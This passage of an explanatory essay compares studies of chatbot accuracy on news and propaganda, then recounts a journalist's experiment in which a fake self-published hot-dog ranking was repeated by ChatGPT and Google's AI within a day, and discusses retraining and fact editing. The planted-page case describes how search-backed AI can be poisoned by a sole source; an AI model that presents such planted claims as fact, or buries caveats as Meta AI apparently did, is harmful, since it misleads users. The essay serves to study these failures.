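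The third test had more encouraging results. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their supporters since December 2025. In July 2026, they asked six chatbots with web access a neutral question and a leading question about each story. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six pointed out the false claim in a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled.

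NPR also found that chatbots were less likely than traditional search engines to leave a false story unchallenged. A search engine failed this test if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of those for which they appeared. Access to search therefore does not guarantee a particular level of accuracy.

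| | EBU and BBC | Full Fact | NPR and NewsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Common news questions in 14 languages | Claims under investigation, mostly about images and videos | False political stories, in English |
| Reliable coverage | Usually plentiful | Often scarce before the fact check | Often available, and NewsGuard had already investigated |
| Systems | Free assistants in 2025 | Models through a developer connection in 2026 | Chatbots with web access in 2026 |
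| Standard | Any significant problem in the reply | Major errors that Full Fact identified | Whether the reply debunked the main claim |
| Result | 20% had significant accuracy problems | 39 errors, with no total number of questions | About 75% debunked |

Much of the difference between the two 2026 tests is probably due to how much reliable text was available. A working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, cited by NPR, found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones were common. Full Fact asked its first questions when a published correction was least likely to exist, while NPR asked about some stories that had been online for months.

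The results also depend on how replies were scored. NPR checked the main claims but not every sentence, so a reply that correctly rejected a false story could pass despite a wrong date or an invented quotation. The EBU's journalists would have counted such errors if they were significant. NPR also reports that researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that the cited sources didn't support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims weren't fabricated, but a reader couldn't verify them from the links.

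Google objected that questions like those in NPR's test are rare. That is a reasonable argument against treating 75% as the accuracy of chatbots in general. But a reader who encounters a false story may well ask a leading question about it, so the test is still useful in that situation.

### When the only source is false

In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, a BBC article from February 2026, Thomas Germain describes what happened when he became the only source on a subject. He published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists by how well they ate hot dogs, with himself first. According to his account, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Hacking AI in Simple Ways to Spread Misinformation* (2026), he based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that didn't exist and included both invented reporters and real ones who had agreed to take part.

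Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI summaries were repeating his claims, though Claude wasn't. The companies are very unlikely to have retrained their models in a day, so the claims almost certainly came from search. The systems had found a relevant page and repeated it accurately, without inventing anything.

Joren and colleagues' check wouldn't have prevented this. Germain's page names the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists, so it is sufficient by their definition. A search for other sources would have found nothing to contradict it, because nobody else had written about the subject. The model could have told the user that the claim came only from Germain, the man it praised, or declined to name a champion.

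One reporter's experiment on a silly subject doesn't show how often this happens. People have little reason to publish corrections about hot dogs, whereas a false claim about a war may attract journalists within hours. But many rare facts, like the hot-dog ranking, appear on only one page. If the fact is about a small company or a little-known person, they may have written that page themselves.

A warning in the reply only partly solves the problem. When NPR and NewsGuard asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, it attributed the claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. The source was a fake video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph and at the end. NPR didn't count the reply as a successful debunking.

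New text can correct or corrupt an answer from search equally quickly. Questions about the hot-dog story became easier to answer once other people had written about it. A reader reported in a 25 February comment on Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) that Grok now described Germain's page as deliberately fake.

### Updating the weights instead

Developers could make models less dependent on search by retraining them more often. This would update their information about office-holders, laws and prices, but would not cover last night's news. The training data would also still contain old answers, and further training on new facts can damage a model's older knowledge.

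A developer could instead edit a single fact in the weights, for example to replace Francis with Leo as pope, but someone first has to notice that the fact has changed. The edit would also need to change related answers, such as who appoints cardinals now or who the previous pope was. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, editing also made Llama far less likely to decline to answer, so correcting one fact may lead a model to invent more answers elsewhere.

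Retraining can still help a system that searches. NPR reports that Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers about false stories once those articles enter the training data. A model trained on an account of how a hoax began may be less likely to repeat it, even when a search finds only pages that present the hoax as true.
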